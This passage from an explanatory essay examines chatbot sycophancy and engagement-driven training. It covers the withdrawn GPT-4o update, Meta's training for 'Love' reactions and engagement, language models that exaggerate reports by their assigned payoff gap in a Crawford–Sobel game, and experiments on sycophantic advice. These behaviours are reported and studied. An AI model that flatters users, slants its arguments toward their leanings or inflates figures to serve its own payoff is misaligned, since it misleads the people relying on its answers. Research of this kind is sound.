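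Two things could explain why so many people complained. The loudest critics may have had different tastes from the test group. People may also like one flattering answer but be tired of flattery by the tenth. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, supports something like the second explanation, saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The platform Kleinberg and colleagues describe makes a similar mistake when it treats a user's impulsive behaviour as their considered judgement.

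OpenAI replaced the withdrawn update with its late-March version, which wasn't neutral either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic.

### Approval, use and return visits

On a feed, a like is a form of engagement. With chatbots, approval (such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers) is different from use (such as sending another message or returning the next day), and training for one can reduce the other.

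In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta researchers Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to win "Love" reactions, the heart that users add to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more than the version without this incentive. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model kept adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use the heart to end a conversation. Training the chatbot to keep people talking would not have rewarded these farewells.

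Still, approval and use are related. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it predicted who would keep using Meta AI. People whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using it in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the product may have been more likely both to give hearts and to keep using it.

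The clearest public case of training chatbots to increase use is Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) states that the goal was to increase engagement. The main reward came from paid annotators, who judged which of two responses was more engaging. Meta also used predictions of whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples. Seven of the eight versions Meta released publicly raised engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on the company's measure of engagement depth. These characters exist mainly for entertainment and companionship, so the results may not carry over to assistants that people consult about practical matters such as taxes.

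The evidence on OpenAI is less direct. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, the blogger ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal article on how the company trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals hardly improved on the company's internal science and reasoning tests. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman asked staff in December 2025 to make "better use of user signals".

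All of that concerns approval rather than use. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo two months later set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This doesn't show that OpenAI rewarded the model for return visits during training. But a company that tests several finished versions and releases the one people come back to is still selecting for return visits, though more slowly than if it trained the model on them.

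Return visits are a better guide to what people want than minutes of use, at least in the two-selves model, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But tracking return visits did not reveal the problem in April 2025, because the sycophantic version did well on that measure too.

### Language models in the Crawford–Sobel game

Approval and retention are indirect evidence of a chatbot's "aims". In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by assigning the aims directly. They had eight language models play the columnist. Each prompt gave the model the true state, a number between 0 and 1, along with both sides' payoffs, and asked for one short message to the reader.

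The researchers wrote the preference gap into the prompt, using values of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. For the four positive gaps, the most informative equilibria have seven, four, three and two intervals, respectively. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and others stressed accuracy and honesty. The reader was a statistical program that had learned from other messages what that model's messages usually meant.

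The table translates the possible messages into the tax example, for a true figure of $400 and a gap of $120.

| Kind of message | Example | Reader who takes it literally supports | Reader who knows the sender's habits supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact truth | "$400" | $400 | $400 |
| Constant exaggeration | "$520" | $520 | $400 |
| Vague, as in equilibrium | "More than $260" | $630 | $630 |
| Babbling | A random figure | The random figure | $500 |

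The benchmark has no separate category for deception. Constant exaggeration comes closest because it misleads anyone who takes the figure literally, but a reader who knows the size of the exaggeration can work out the true figure.

The models reported the state exactly when there was no gap and mostly added the gap to the state when there was one. When the gap was 0.01, 99.5% of the reported figures were within 0.002 of the state plus the gap. That includes responses to prompts that stressed honesty, which differed little from responses to the payoff prompts. On a scale where 1 means the reader learns everything, the messages averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 across the positive gaps, while the equilibria would give between 0.18 and 0.53.

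The models thus behaved like the columnist on her first day, before she realises that readers will subtract her exaggeration. The four "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer, did better when the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, and often named the correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84–99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B almost never did.

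The successful models may not have worked this out themselves, because the formula is standard and was probably in their training data. When the researchers gave them an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected the number with any regularity, in 9–35% of its messages.

Vagueness would also have been a mistake here, because the program already corrected for each model's exaggeration. With a gap of 0.12, the sender lost 0.0144 with an exact message and 0.0496 with the vaguer equilibrium message. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore don't claim to know what the models would do if vagueness were the better choice.

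The results are evidence against simply applying the Crawford–Sobel view to chatbots, which would mean that a gap between the chatbot's aims and the user's makes its answers uninformative. But they are only mildly reassuring, because a person who asks a shopping assistant for advice doesn't see the line in the prompt that sets its commission, and may well take the inflated figure literally. The state was also a single number, so the game couldn't test whether a model would report some facts and leave out inconvenient ones, which readers couldn't recover by subtracting 0.12.

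### Narrow questions

A chatbot with no slant of its own can also leave people with a narrow view if they ask narrow questions and it answers exactly what they asked. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of search engines and chatbots, including Google and ChatGPT. People's beliefs influenced the words they searched with. Someone who suspects caffeine is unhealthy, for example, is more likely to ask about its risks than its benefits. The results then matched the question so closely that they did little to change the belief.

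Encouraging people to correct for this themselves had limited success. When Leung and Urminsky instead tested a search engine and a chatbot designed to give broader results, people changed their minds more.

This narrowing starts with the user, but neither preference-based explanation fits it well. Readers who wanted comfort should have resisted the broader answers. An efficient searcher, like the parent in Hu and colleagues' model, would look for evidence that could overturn the plan, so someone worried about caffeine should ask about its benefits. It seems more likely that people phrase a question around what they already have in mind and don't notice what the wording excludes. The software adds to the narrowing by answering the question as literally worded.

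A conversation may make the questions narrower still. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao compared ordinary web search with conversational search, in which a language model answers. People asked more one-sided questions in the conversational version, and a chatbot that shared their opinion made this worse. This resembles the feedback loop on a feed, but it can run within minutes and without retraining because each answer influences the next question.

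### Answers that bend towards the user

Sycophancy adds a slant that the user didn't ask for. Evidence on whether it makes opinions more extreme is mixed, and the results depend on how sycophantic the chatbot is. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) summarises an experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) on four highly polarised political issues. Standard models had no effect on people's attitudes, but models that the researchers had made explicitly sycophantic, or explicitly the opposite, sometimes shifted them.

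They also describe an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which people who discussed a past quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the relationship than people who used a critical one. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism.

These findings support a conditional version of the view that the training objective causes the narrowing. A developer that rewarded agreement strongly enough could probably move people's opinions, but ordinary chatbots had no detectable effect of this kind in the political experiment.

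Most research on chatbots measures such beliefs or decisions after a short conversation, not how the information people see changes over months. A sycophantic chatbot could make someone more certain while quoting ten different newspapers. Even a neutral chatbot could narrow what people see if it drew every answer from the same encyclopedia.

### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer together

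The result of the broadest experiment so far was the opposite of what most researchers expected. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of thirty, which ranged from estimating a tax bill to dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot used either an ordinary prompt or one instructing it to make participants feel confident in their leaning.

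If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favoured, people who leaned opposite ways should end up further apart. The table shows the distance between them, measured in standard deviations of the choices people made alone.

| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
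| Distance between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. In all thirty tasks, it agreed with participants and flattered them on average, and it was more likely to raise arguments that favoured their side. Yet it narrowed the distance between the groups by about a fifth. It also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had predicted that the groups would move apart, although the survey had just drawn their attention to sycophancy.

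Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of the benefit. The distance was significantly larger than with the ordinary chatbot and statistically indistinguishable from the distance with no chatbot. So sycophancy did push people apart, but another effect of the ordinary chatbot outweighed it.

That something was probably information, since even the ordinary chatbot's slanted advice included many arguments against the user's leaning, some of which the user may not have thought of. The groups moved closer together in conversations where the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. Time spent chatting made no difference. These are only correlations, because the researchers didn't assign particular arguments at random.

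Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people also expect some flattery and discount it. In their model, a slant that users correctly anticipate has no effect on average, but an unusually large one does. As this would predict, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Users who discount the flattery they expect would find a change like the April 2025 update hardest to handle, because the chatbot's slant grew suddenly and without warning. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

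However, discounting a chatbot's answers can't recover information it leaves out. The more sycophantic version stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, which may be why its users gained less.

This experiment is good evidence that people learn from a chatbot even when it tells them things they didn't want to hear. It therefore supports the explanations in which people consult sources for information more than the one in which they want comfort. It does not test Crawford and Sobel's claim about shared aims, because participants had no reason to think one chatbot's aims were closer to theirs than another's.

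The setting also favoured learning. In most of the tasks, participants' pay depended on their choices. Few tasks touched on political identity, and nobody came back to the same question day after day. A user whose marriage is going badly, or who has been in a political argument for years, may be much less interested in the other side's case.

Convergence isn't always an improvement, either. People should agree on the size of a tax bill, but those who differ in generosity have no obvious reason to give a stranger similar amounts. If a few models offer hundreds of millions of people the same arguments, each person may consider more arguments than they would have alone while the population becomes more alike. This is the diversity paradox again, and the experiment can't show whether it occurred because it measured the distance between two groups, not the variety of what anyone read.

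### Do users want more agreement?

If users rewarded every increase in sycophancy, competition would soon push chatbots past the level in this experiment. To look for signs of this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, none was as sycophantic as the stronger version, and average sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

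Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. These differences are tiny, but they don't fit the idea that people will always choose the more flattering adviser.

OpenAI's test users had preferred the more sycophantic model. Both results can be right if people like agreement up to a point and are put off by more. The purpose of the conversation could also matter. Someone who could lose money on a wrong answer has more use for a correction than someone who wants company.

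An average can also hide a minority with much stronger preferences. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users told the company they felt they had lost a friend. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. Many of them objected, Fortune reported, partly because the newer model seemed cold. They may have valued GPT-4o's warmth more than its agreement, and nobody has separated the two preferences.

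OpenAI now lets users choose a personality for ChatGPT, with options such as "candid" and "friendly". Sycophancy is self-selected personalisation for users who choose "friendly" because they hope to hear fewer objections.
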